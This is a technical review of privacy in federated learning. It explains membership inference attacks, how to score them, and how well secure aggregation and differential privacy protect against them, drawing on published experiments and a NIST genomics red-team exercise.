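# Combining privacy defences in federated learning against membership inference

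## Federated learning, membership inference and the main defences

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders. Each holder, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A central server combines the updates into a shared global model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed text that make good training data but that few owners would want in a data centre. Hospitals and banks can use the same method, with a handful of institutions in place of millions of devices.

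In federated learning, clients keep their records, but the updates they send are computed from those records and carry traces of them. McMahan and colleagues noted that when a model represents text as a list of the words that occur in it, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Most models reveal less, and the usual threat is membership inference, in which an attacker who holds a particular record tries to decide whether it was in the training data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer, where anyone who establishes that a patient's record was used in training may infer that the patient has cancer. Membership inference also has legitimate uses, such as checking whether a company erased a record after a deletion request.

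### One round of training

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains it for one or more passes over its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the returned models, weighting each client by its share of the records:

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

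Here w_k is the model of client k after local training, n_k is the number of records that client holds, and n is the total. Suppose three hospitals train a model with two parameters, which start the round at (1.0, 2.0).

| Hospital | Records | Model after local training | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (2.0, 2.1) | (+1.0, +0.1) | (+0.10, +0.01) |
| B | 300 | (1.3, 1.9) | (+0.3, −0.1) | (+0.09, −0.03) |
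| C | 600 | (0.9, 2.2) | (−0.1, +0.2) | (−0.06, +0.12) |

The weighted updates add up to (+0.13, +0.10), so the new global model is (1.13, 2.10), and the next round starts from there. Training on Hospital A's records raised the first parameter by 1.0, but A holds a tenth of the records, so its update adds only 0.10 to the total. Real models have millions of parameters, and training can run to hundreds of rounds.

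### What each observer sees

The server receives every hospital's update in every round, so it can study hospital A's updates separately. The other hospitals see less. Hospital C knows the global model before and after the round. If it also knows its own weight, it can subtract its own contribution, which leaves (+0.19, −0.02) as the combined contribution of A and B. It cannot tell how much of that came from A. An outsider, such as a customer using the finished product, sees only the final model, and perhaps only its answers.

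*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measured how accurately an attacker in each of these positions could tell members from non-members. Four participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. A curious server was right 79.2% of the time and a curious participant 72.2%. A similar attack on a finished model of the same type reached 74.3%, but the comparison is loose because that model had trained in one place on all 50,000 training images. Adding participants gives some protection against other clients. With a different network, a participant's attack accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. The attacker in the federated CIFAR-100 tests had a large advantage because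 it already knew 15,000 of the members.

All of these attackers were honest-but-curious, meaning that they followed the protocol and tried to learn from whatever they saw. A malicious attacker can break the protocol. Nasr and colleagues let the server cut one participant off from the others' updates and deliberately worsen the model on the record in question. If the participant holds that record, its next round of training sharply reduces the model's error on it, which the server can detect. This raised the attack's accuracy from 79.2% to 87.3%.

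### How to score an attack

Accuracy was the usual measure of membership inference attacks at the time, but it is a poor one. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) show why in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Put in terms of 10,000 people, the first attack identifies 10 of them with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first exposes ten people, while the second is practically useless.

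Overall accuracy can also be misleading for real attacks. The simplest membership test uses the loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is for a record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. Carlini and colleagues ran this test on an image classifier and got an accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable at finding members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The test was good at identifying non-members but had almost no power to identify members.

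Better measures use the score that an attack gives each record. The attack calls a record a member if its score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that pass. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

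AUC is still an average, and more than half of it can come from thresholds at which the attacker would label most non-members as members. The attack that exposes ten people for certain has an AUC barely above 0.5, the score for guessing. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The loss test scored 0% on that measure. Such a low rate makes sense when members are rare. If 1,000 of a million candidates are members, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly labels nearly 10,000 people as members, and about nine in ten of its labels are false even if it finds every member. Later papers have adopted the recommendation. In *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack paper, the main measures all concern low false positive rates and the full AUC appears only for reference.

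### Why many rounds tell more than one

A single loss value is hard to interpret because some records are easy even for models that never trained on them. For example, the finished model may have the same low loss on an ordinary photograph of an apple, which any decent model would recognise, and on a strange picture that it gets right only because it trained on it. Tracking the loss over many rounds can separate the two. The apple's loss falls early and in every client's model, while the strange picture's loss keeps falling mainly in the model of the client that holds it.

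In federated learning, the server and the clients normally receive this history. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, plotted the average loss of members and non-members during training and found that the gap widened markedly after about 60 rounds. They use the term "trajectory-based" for attacks that use this history.

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an attacker gains by tracking losses across training rounds. Ten clients trained a CIFAR-100 classifier for up to 300 rounds while the server tried to infer membership. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test on the loss alone found 0.18% of the members, barely better than chance. A test on the series of losses over the rounds found 25.3%, and AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.82. The paper's own attack also compares the target client's update with the other clients' updates. Since the clients' datasets do not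 overlap, those updates show the server what an update looks like when the record is absent. The stronger version of this attack found 67% of the members.

Their results also support the warning about AUC. Of two older attacks in the same comparison, the one with an AUC of 0.61 found 20.5% of members at the strict threshold, while the one with an AUC of 0.78 found 7.3%.

Late rounds tend to reveal the most. Nasr and colleagues gave the server five snapshots of the model and varied only when it took them. The attack was 57.4% accurate with snapshots from epochs 5 to 25 (an epoch is one pass over the data) and 85.1% accurate with snapshots from epochs 100 to 300. The gain may level off, since Zhu and colleagues' attack peaked at around round 200 and then weakened slightly. An outsider can also get part of the history if the owner keeps releasing new versions of a model. The attack in *Timing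 is Everything* (2026) needs only the answers of successive versions to infer whether and when a record was used.

### The main defences

**Partial sharing** means that a client sends only some entries of its update. In top-k sparsification, it sends the k entries with the largest magnitude. With k = 1 in the example above, hospital A would send only its +1.0, B only its +0.3 and C only its +0.2 for the second parameter. This saves bandwidth and gives the server less information, but hospital A still sends the entry that made it conspicuous. The survey by Bai, Hu and colleagues cites a test on a two-party text sentiment classifier in which sharing only 10% of the updates lowered an attack's AUC from 0.93 to 0.84.

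**Secure aggregation** lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. Many protocols do this by adding random masks that cancel in the sum. For example, the weighted updates to the first parameter from hospitals A, B and C are 0.10, 0.09 and −0.06. A and B secretly agree on the number 7, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C agree on 4, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 7.10, −2.91 and −4.06, which still add up to 0.13. If the masks are drawn at random from a large enough range, the server learns nothing from any one of these figures alone. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad overview of the field, also describes protocols that add encrypted updates without decrypting them, or split the work among several servers that must not pool what they see. Secure aggregation leaves the global model essentially unchanged,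 so accuracy does not suffer. It does require extra computation and communication, and the sum can still leak information, to a degree that depends on the number of clients and the size of the model.

**Differential privacy** deals with what the result reveals, whoever computes it. It is a mathematical limit on how far one person's or one record's data can change the distribution of what comes out. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

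P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1; at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the formula alone guarantees little. To meet the condition, the system first clips each update, shrinking any that exceed a maximum length, and then adds random noise scaled to that length. A limit of 0.5 would cut hospital A's update from (1.0, 0.1) to about (0.50, 0.05) and leave the other two unchanged. With local noise, each client adds the full amount before sending its update, while with central noise, the server adds it to the total. With distributed noise, each client adds a share too small to protect its own update. Only the total has full protection, so something else must hide the individual updates.

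The guarantee also depends on the definition of "neighbouring", which sets the unit of privacy. If D and D′ differ in one record, the guarantee is record-level and covers one patient's entry at hospital A. If they differ in everything one client holds, it is client-level and hides whether hospital A took part. When the clients are phones, each client is usually one person, so client-level privacy is the natural choice and the stronger one. It suits hospitals less well because several hospitals may hold records for the same patient. Bai, Hu and colleagues pair local noise with record-level protection and central noise with client-level protection. This matches common practice, but where the noise is added does not determine the unit of privacy. A client can also clip its whole update and add noise to it to hide all of its data.

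Some defences add **noise without a formal guarantee**, shaping it to confuse known attacks while harming the model as little as possible. In one scheme that the survey describes, the server sends clients a disturbed model and later removes the disturbance from what they return, so the trained model loses no accuracy. The scheme works only for one family of networks and requires clients to trust the server. Such designs often keep more accuracy than differential privacy does, but they don't guarantee protection against better attacks.

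### Which defence stops which observer

Bai, Hu and colleagues add a fourth family, anomaly detection, in which a client watches for signs of tampering, such as a training record that the model suddenly starts to get wrong, and drops that record from later training. They say differential privacy protects against attackers on all sides, but it protects against the server only if the clients add the noise, because a server that adds it has already seen the raw updates. The outside attacker they consider is mainly an eavesdropper on the traffic. The column for the finished model is based on whether a defence changes that model.

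| Defence | Curious server | Other clients | Outsider with the finished model | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sharing | Slight protection | Slight protection | Slight protection | Must still send informative entries |
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates | None | None | Heavy computation; exposed to malicious clients |
| Differential privacy, local noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large loss of accuracy |
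| Differential privacy, central noise | None | Yes | Yes | Loss of accuracy; training can fail with few clients |
| Noise without a formal guarantee | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | No proof against new attacks |
| Anomaly detection | Active attacks only | Active attacks only | None | Fails against passive attacks |

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a 2026 review of federated learning, is more favourable, reporting that published defences mostly achieve substantial gains in privacy with negligible loss of accuracy. Much of the difference is probably due to the attacks used to test the defences. A defence that does well against an attack on one snapshot of the model may do badly against one that follows the whole of training. Bai, Liu and colleagues ran seven trajectory-based attacks on a CIFAR-100 model, with two of the ten clients defending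 themselves. Every attack scored at least as high an AUC against clients that used sparsification or plain noise as it did with no defence.

Bai, Hu and colleagues conclude that no existing defence protects membership fully, and they suggest that combining several could do better. Combining them makes sense because, as the table shows, secure aggregation protects against the server and noise protects against clients and outsiders. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had already described a similar principle, called "Privacy in Depth", of building the system so that if one safeguard fails, another still holds.

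But the survey suggested this only as future research and included no experiment to test it. It describes hybrids that others had built, including one in which each client adds noise and then encrypts its model, reportedly with little loss of accuracy. These schemes could not be ranked because researchers had tested defences on different datasets and networks. Adding a second defence does not guarantee much either. Zhu and colleagues tested one pair, which altered the training images and trained on only a selection of them. It gave some of the best trade-offs in their study, but membership information still leaked whenever the model kept its performance.

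## Secure aggregation tested on its own

Because secure aggregation barely reduces accuracy, some projects use it as their only defence. Whether that is enough depends on how well the sum of the clients' updates hides each individual update.

### How the masks cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol for phones, which drop off the network without warning and can usually reach one another only through the server. The protocol uses whole numbers that wrap round at a limit, like the hours on a clock. Suppose the limit is 100 and the three hospitals send their weighted updates to the first parameter in hundredths. Hospital A has 10, B has 9 and C has −6, which counts as 94. As in the earlier example, each pair of hospitals agrees on a mask, now drawn at random from 0 to 99.

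| Hospital | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +37 (with B), +81 (with C) | 28 |
| B | 9 | −37 (with A), +58 (with C) | 30 |
| C | 94 | −81 (with A), −58 (with B) | 55 |

The three numbers add up to 113, which wraps round to 13, the correct total. The server can infer nothing about A's true value from the 28 alone, because A was just as likely to send 28 if its true value had been 60. For a model with millions of parameters, each pair of clients agrees on one short secret and expands it into a full-length mask with the same pseudorandom generator. In the fuller protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), with 1,024 clients and about a million values per client, each client sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection.

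If hospital C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks but before sending its number, the server has only 28 and 30, which add up to 58, although the true total for A and B is 19. The extra 39 comes from the masks that A and B share with C (81 + 58 = 139, which is 39 modulo 100). To allow for this, every client splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives one share of each secret to each of the other clients. Any group of at least a set size, which must be more than half of the clients, can rebuild a secret, and a smaller group learns nothing. A and B send the server their shares of C's secret, and the server uses them to calculate the 39 and subtract it.

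If C were only slow, this repair would expose its value. Its 55 would arrive after the server had learned both masks, and 55 + 139 wraps round to 94, C's true value. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits that into shares too. If C's second mask is 23, it sends 78. For each client, the server may request the shares of the paired masks if the client dropped out, or the shares of the second mask if the client's number arrived. Honest clients never release both for the same client, so the value in a late message stays hidden.

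*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting network intrusions across oilfield sites, tested how much an attacker can infer when no single server sees a client's whole update. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to two different servers. With ordinary updates, the attacker's estimate of each site's mix of attack types had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. A site's most common type was among the attacker's top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With only one server's parts, the correlation fell to 0.00 and the success rate to 20%. Any working implementation should give this result, since one part alone is random. When the two servers pooled their parts, the attack succeeded as often as it had with ordinary updates.

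### The other clients' updates as noise

Under secure aggregation, the server still sees the total of the clients' updates. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) asked whether a server that knows a client sent one of two possible updates can tell from the total which one it was. They analysed secure aggregation as a form of local differential privacy in which nobody adds noise and only the other clients' updates hide the client's own.

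1. The server sees x + (x₁ + … + xₙ), where x is the target's update and the rest come from n other clients. It knows that x is either u or v.
2. If the other updates are independent and none dominates, their sum tends towards a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution as n grows. The server therefore has to tell apart two bell curves of the same shape, one shifted by u and the other by v.
3. How easily it can do so depends on the distance between u and v, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records its spread in every direction, this separation is Δ = √((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v)).
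4. Clipping limits every update to length r, so one client's variance, added up over all d parameters, is at most r². For n clients it is at most nr². That amount has to cover d directions, so at least one direction has a variance of nr²/d or less.
5. Let u and v both have length r and point opposite ways along that direction. They are 2r apart, and the standard deviation is at most r√(n/d). Dividing one by the other gives Δ ≥ 2√(d/n).

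Tighter clipping does not help because it shrinks the noise as much as the update that the noise should hide. The clipping length r therefore cancels out, and only the number of parameters and the number of clients matter. The table gives the error rate of a server whose false positive and false negative rates are equal, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Parameters (d) | Other clients (n) | Separation, at least | Server's error rate, at most |
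|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 89 | 3.1 | 6% |
| 210 | 840 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 7,850 | 89 | 18.8 | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 1.0 | 31% |

A separation of 1 requires 4d other clients, which is 840 for a model with only 210 parameters. A linear classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images of digits has 7,850 parameters. No realistic round has enough clients for an ordinary neural network.

### The audit and its limits

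Ngo and colleagues then tested the theory with an audit, which attacks a system many times and uses the error rates to work out how weak its guarantee must be. They trained models on US census records (Adult) and handwritten digits (EMNIST Digits). Of the 100 clients, 60 to 90 took part in a round, and the audit covered only the first. In each of 5,000 trials, the server tried to tell which of two updates the target had sent.

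On Adult, the server's false positive rate and false negative rate were both as low as 0.005. Differential privacy requires the true positive rate to be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The true positive rate here was 0.995, which is 199 times the false positive rate, so ε must be at least about 5.3 if δ is tiny. Two bell curves with those error rates would be about 5.2 standard deviations apart, well above the minimum of 3.1. That is plausible because real updates vary much more in some directions than in others, so they provide little masking in the directions where they vary least. An audit of 5,000 trials could show only that ε is at least about 7, even if the server never made a mistake.

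These results show that secure aggregation cannot be relied on to provide differential privacy by itself. They are much weaker evidence of how many patients a curious server could identify, because the audit used a worst-case pair of whole updates, and one record usually changes an update far less. For example, a client might take a single training step on 300 records and limit each record's influence to the length allowed for a whole update. Replacing one record would then move the client's average by at most 1/300 of the largest possible gap between two updates. With the same noise, a separation of 3.1 becomes 0.01, so the server could do little better than guess. If the noise were fresh in every round, 300 rounds would raise the separation to about 0.18, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.55. The server would also have to know the client's other records to compare the update with and without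 the record in question.

The server also needs to know how the other clients' updates vary, but this is less of an obstacle. The server chose the starting model, so if it has data similar to the clients' data, it can train imitation clients and measure the spread of their updates. This is easy with census records and harder with hospitals whose patients differ in ways the server does not know.

### Records that stand out

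The calculation with 300 records assumes that the other clients' noise covers the direction in which the record moves the update. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, give an example where this assumption fails. Four clients send updates, and three of them have zeros in the last quarter of the entries, so that part of the sum comes only from the fourth client. If one of the fourth client's records changes that part of its update, the server sees the change exactly, because the other three clients add nothing there to hide it.

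Zhang and colleagues prove that secure aggregation alone can give record-level differential privacy only if the gradient of any record a client might hold (the direction in which that record pushes the model) is a weighted combination of the gradients of the records already in training. Otherwise, no finite ε holds at any useful δ. Large neural networks have more parameters than there are training records, so many directions cannot be formed by combining the training gradients. A consortium also cannot easily check the condition, because doing so requires every client's individual gradients, which secure aggregation hides. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients still have to add noise.

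Bonawitz and colleagues note that when phones train a model on typed text, the server can learn from the sum that at least one phone's owner typed a certain rare word, but not whose phone it was. If the word is a surname, that may be enough to identify the person. The protocol in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore reveals an entry of the sum only if a minimum number of clients contributed a nonzero value to it. To count contributors, the protocol has to show the server which entries each client changed. This can disclose sensitive properties of a client's data, and the protocol does not protect against it.

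Repeated sums can expose a client too. Suppose all three hospitals take part in one round and their updates to the first parameter add up to 0.13. In the next round A is missing and the total is 0.03. If the hospitals' updates have barely changed, the server can estimate A's contribution as 0.10. *Armadillo* (2025), a newer secure aggregation protocol, cites work by So and colleagues that demonstrates this kind of leak over many rounds and recommends choosing the groups of participants carefully.

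Secure aggregation protects small consortia least because each sum has few contributors. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) includes a test on federated language models for question answering in which a server that saw only summed gradients could still extract information about the distribution of the clients' data.

### No protection against other clients

Secure aggregation changes only what the server sees. Each client still receives the new global model every round and can subtract its own contribution from the total, as hospital C could in the earlier example. With only two clients, each can recover the other's update exactly. Under secure aggregation, the server has slightly less information than a client, which also has its own update.

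The curious participant in the experiments of Nasr and colleagues would therefore infer membership just as well with the masks in place, and the server would still see much the same information as the participant. Adding noise to the sum remedies this.

### The case for using it alone

The worst-case results do not show what happens to a typical client. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures average leakage, meaning how much the server can expect to learn about a client's data from the total. Its upper bound on this leakage falls roughly in proportion to the number of clients and grows with the number of rounds. The bound also rises with the number of parameters, so it depends on the ratio of parameters to clients, as the Ngo bound does. The disagreement is mainly about whom to protect, because average leakage can be low while one unusual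 record is completely exposed.

*FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) uses secure aggregation without noise to let hospitals jointly find patterns in gene activity, such as signs of particular cell types. Each hospital computes a table of how its genes vary together, and the server receives only the sum of the tables. Malpetti and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out noise. Noise strong enough to give a good privacy guarantee could spoil results in data with thousands of genes per patient. Gene activity also identifies people less readily than their DNA does, because it changes with tissue and disease, although researchers have linked such data to known individuals. The obstacle to pooling data is also often legal or institutional. In tests with exact sums, the federated method produced results statistically indistinguishable from those of training on pooled data.

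The experiments simulated a consortium of three kidney-cancer cohorts, with 618, 323 and 91 samples, and another of four cohorts, mostly from leukaemia and sepsis studies. The curious server used the summed table to find all the directions in which the training samples vary, then tried to rebuild a candidate's gene profile from them. The error should be smaller for members, because their own profiles helped define those directions.

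Without public data, the kidney consortium had 927 training samples and 18,113 genes, and the attack's AUC was close to 1. The masks hid each hospital's contribution, but the attack could still identify training samples from the total. Adding all the available public data raised the number of samples to 10,211, still fewer than the number of genes, and the attack remained highly effective. When the team kept only the 2,000 most variable genes, the AUC fell towards 0.5 once samples outnumbered genes, which took 15% of the public data.

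The sudden drop follows from the condition that Zhang and colleagues proved. When there are fewer samples than genes, the samples cannot fill the space of possible gene profiles, so a member's profile fits the training directions exactly while a new patient's almost certainly does not. Once the samples fill the space, new patients fit exactly too. Malpetti and colleagues therefore advise consortia to add public data or drop genes until samples clearly outnumber genes. The server could undo some of this protection by subtracting the public samples, so each hospital keeps secret which public samples it used for training.

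This is a practical recipe, but the evidence for it is weaker than the AUC figures make it look. Each hospital held back about a tenth of its samples as non-members, or about 8 to 62 people in the private cohorts. That is too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the AUC can be near 0.5 even when a few patients are exposed. The study also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. If some hospitals collude with the server, the server can subtract their tables from the sum, and the remainder may again cover too few samples to hide anyone.

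Secure aggregation also leaves the released model unprotected. Malpetti and colleagues tested that model with a similar attack and found that more public data generally weakened it. For two of the four hospitals in the second consortium, however, the attack hardly weakened, and a different random split of the samples gave the same result. As a safeguard, each hospital runs the attack on its own training and held-back samples before release, and can block the release if the attack distinguishes them too well.

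## Differential privacy tested on its own

Secure aggregation leaves the total and the finished model open to attack, and differential privacy is meant to close that gap.

### What epsilon allows an attacker

Let S be the set of released results, such as updates or finished models, for which a membership attack outputs "member". Let D be a dataset that contains the record being tested, and D′ the same dataset without it.

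1. If the record was in training, the attack is right whenever the result falls in S. The true positive rate is therefore P[M(D) ∈ S].
2. If the record was not in training, the attack is wrong whenever the result falls in S. The false positive rate is therefore P[M(D′) ∈ S].
3. Substituting the two rates into the definition of differential privacy gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

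Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, give the same bound. The bound holds regardless of how the attack works or what else the attacker knows, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped. Applying the swapped version to the results outside S gives a second limit on the true positive rate, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − false positive rate), which stays below 100%. The lower of the two limits applies. The table uses a false positive rate of 0.1% and a δ of 0.00001.

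| Epsilon | e^ε | Most members an attacker can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Suppose again that 1,000 of a million candidates are members. At epsilon 1, an attacker who wrongly labels about 1,000 people as members can expect to find at most three real ones. At epsilon 10, the same attacker might find all 1,000, so the formula gives almost no guarantee, and measurement is the only way to tell whether the noise protects anyone.

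*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) points out that the limit is tight but that training at ε = 8 can still give some protection. This is because a single pair of ε and δ has to cover the worst procedure that satisfies it, and the usual training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), protects much better than the worst. DP-SGD trains on small random batches. At each step it clips every record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

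*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares two limits on membership inference for one image classifier trained with DP-SGD. Based only on the classifier's epsilon, about 7.5 at a δ of 0.00001, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could find at most 99.95% of members. An exact analysis of the same training run lowers that limit to 61%.

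They recommend replacing epsilon with μ, the distance in standard deviations between the two bell curves that the attacker has to tell apart. This is the same kind of separation that Ngo and colleagues calculated for secure aggregation. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the limit is

true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

If an attacker can find at most 61% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, μ is about 1.56. With the same μ, an attacker can find at most about 6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is more than 20 times the limit at epsilon 1. Gomez and colleagues also warn against comparing epsilons that come with different values of δ. A model with epsilon 8 at a δ of one in a billion can be more private in every respect than one with epsilon 6 at a δ of one in 100,000.

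Epsilon also depends on how carefully it is calculated. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with a fixed amount of noise, then calculated epsilon for that model in three ways and got 10, 8,421 and 37,722. A membership test based on the model's loss identified 7.8% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 5% for random guessing. The attack was weak, so a stronger one might identify more.

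### The NIST genomics exercise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publicly invited teams to attack models trained by federated learning on genetic data, to test how much protection large epsilons give. NIST assumed that the server was untrustworthy and that each client added its own noise. The data came from soybean plants and, in a later phase, from dogs, as stand-ins for human patients.

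In the soybean task, four clients trained neural networks to predict which of four colour categories a plant's seed coat belonged to, using 125,767 gene variants. Mitchell (2025), in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, lists three versions of the models: one without noise, one at epsilon 200 and one at epsilon 10. All trained for 100 epochs. The noise was record-level, so it was meant to hide whether any one plant was in the training data.

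de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the exercise from the side of the attackers, having entered the attack with the best overall score in the membership track. The attackers had:

- the four clients' models, which they could query to get a probability for each colour;
- 23 to 95 "relevant" records per client, some of which the client had used in training;
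- 20 to 83 "external" records per client, which no client had used;
- the membership list for Client 4, as if that client had colluded with the server;
- 73 challenge records, with the task of naming the client that had trained on each one, or none.

NIST scored each entry by the share of challenge records it got right. Random assignment gets about 26%.

The winning attack combines several weak signals. Seven standard classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, learn to tell relevant records from external ones using the target model's predictions. Their training labels are poor, since only 13 of Client 4's 23 relevant records were members. Another classifier is trained on Client 4, where the attacker knows the true membership, to convert the seven resulting scores and the target model's loss into a probability of membership for each record. The attacker uses the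 external records to adjust this classifier to each of the other clients. The attack assigns each challenge record to the client with the highest probability if that probability is well above the average for all three, and otherwise labels it a non-member.

To measure how the noise affected the models, de Carvalho Bertoli ran a separate simulation with four clients and 50 rounds, and tested the models on held-out plants.

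| Privacy level | Winning attack | Best of seven baseline attacks | Model accuracy in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% (39 of 73) | 30.1% | about 93% |
| Epsilon 200 | 38.4% (28 of 73) | 28.8% | 80–85% |
| Epsilon 10 | 24.7% (18 of 73) | 27.4% | 16–47% |

At epsilon 200 the formula allows an attacker to find every member, yet the noise cut the number of correct answers from 39 to 28. That was seven more than the best baseline, although with only 73 records the difference could be due to chance. At epsilon 10 no attack did noticeably better than random assignment, but the models had largely stopped working on a task where guessing one of four colours would be right about 25% of the time.

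Results at a low false positive rate are available only for Client 4, which had 13 members and 103 non-members. The combined attack had to work without the client's full list, so de Carvalho Bertoli trained it on part of these records and tested it on the rest. With at most 1% false positives, the attack found 46% of members when no noise was added, 31% at epsilon 200 and none at epsilon 10. A simplified version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which uses only the loss, found 92% of members when no noise was added but none at epsilon 200. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that epsilon 200 was safe.

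The zero at epsilon 10 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that finds a fifth of members on average would still miss all 13 about once in 18 tries.

### NIST's own reading

NIST reached a less favourable conclusion from all the entries. According to its *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), the most successful membership attacks did about equally well at epsilon 10, at epsilon 200 and without noise, and the best attack on the most vulnerable client was right 80% of the time. As the organisers lowered epsilon, attacks kept succeeding long after the models had become useless for their task. One entrant built a highly successful attack with the standard version of GPT-4o, so the attacks did not require a specialist.

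The two accounts partly measure different things. De Carvalho Bertoli followed one attack across all the clients, while NIST looked at the best attacks and the weakest client. The accuracy figures differ for a similar reason. NIST chose epsilons at which the models correctly classified at least 70% of their own training records, except at the smallest client. After 100 epochs, a model can reach that accuracy and still fail on new plants.

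Some of the attacks' success may not have depended on the models. NIST had divided the plants among the clients along genetic lines, to imitate hospitals with different patients, so a genome alone gives some hint of which client holds it. Mitchell describes a team that assumed soybeans from the same region have similar genomes and trained classifiers on the relevant and external records. Adding noise when training the target models cannot stop such an inference. Erlingsson and colleagues point out that even a very private model can appear to leak if members and non-members come from different populations. The epsilon limit compares the same record inside and outside the training data, and does not account for differences between groups of records. An attack that ignored the models would have shown how much of the 80% came from the genomes, and a fair test of noise needs that comparison.

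Mitchell reports that most teams identified 20–30% of records even with noise, but random assignment does equally well, so this result is not evidence that the noise failed.

NIST attributes the poor trade-off to the shape of the data. Differential privacy works best with many people and few measurements per person, while a hospital may have 50 to 100 patients with a given condition and millions of genetic measurements for each. The dog-breed task needed an epsilon of at least 20 to reach the 70% target. NIST recommends using public knowledge about genomes to greatly reduce the number of measurements before training, so that a model can learn even with strong noise.

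### Why noise costs more with few clients

Client-level protection makes the shortage of data worse, because the noise has to hide everything a client sends, however many records it holds. Suppose all n clients take part in all T rounds, and the server clips each update to length C and adds the noise.

1. One client can change the total by at most C in each round. If the noise has a standard deviation of z·C in every parameter, the attacker's two bell curves are 1/z apart after one round and √T/z apart after T rounds. Keeping the distance at μ therefore requires z = √T/μ.
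2. The server divides the total by n, which leaves noise of zC/n in each parameter. Over d parameters, the noise has a length of about zC√d/n.
3. Random noise from different rounds partly cancels, so over T rounds it grows by a factor of √T. With the z from step 1, its total length is TC√d/(nμ).
4. The real updates can add up to a length of at most TC, and only if they all point the same way.

Dividing the noise by the largest possible signal gives √d/(nμ), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of clients and μ sets the strength of the protection. The clipping length and the number of rounds cancel out. The table uses μ = 1.56, the value from the image classifier above.

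| Clients | Noise relative to signal, 10,000 parameters | Noise relative to signal, 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 128 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.0064 | 0.064 |

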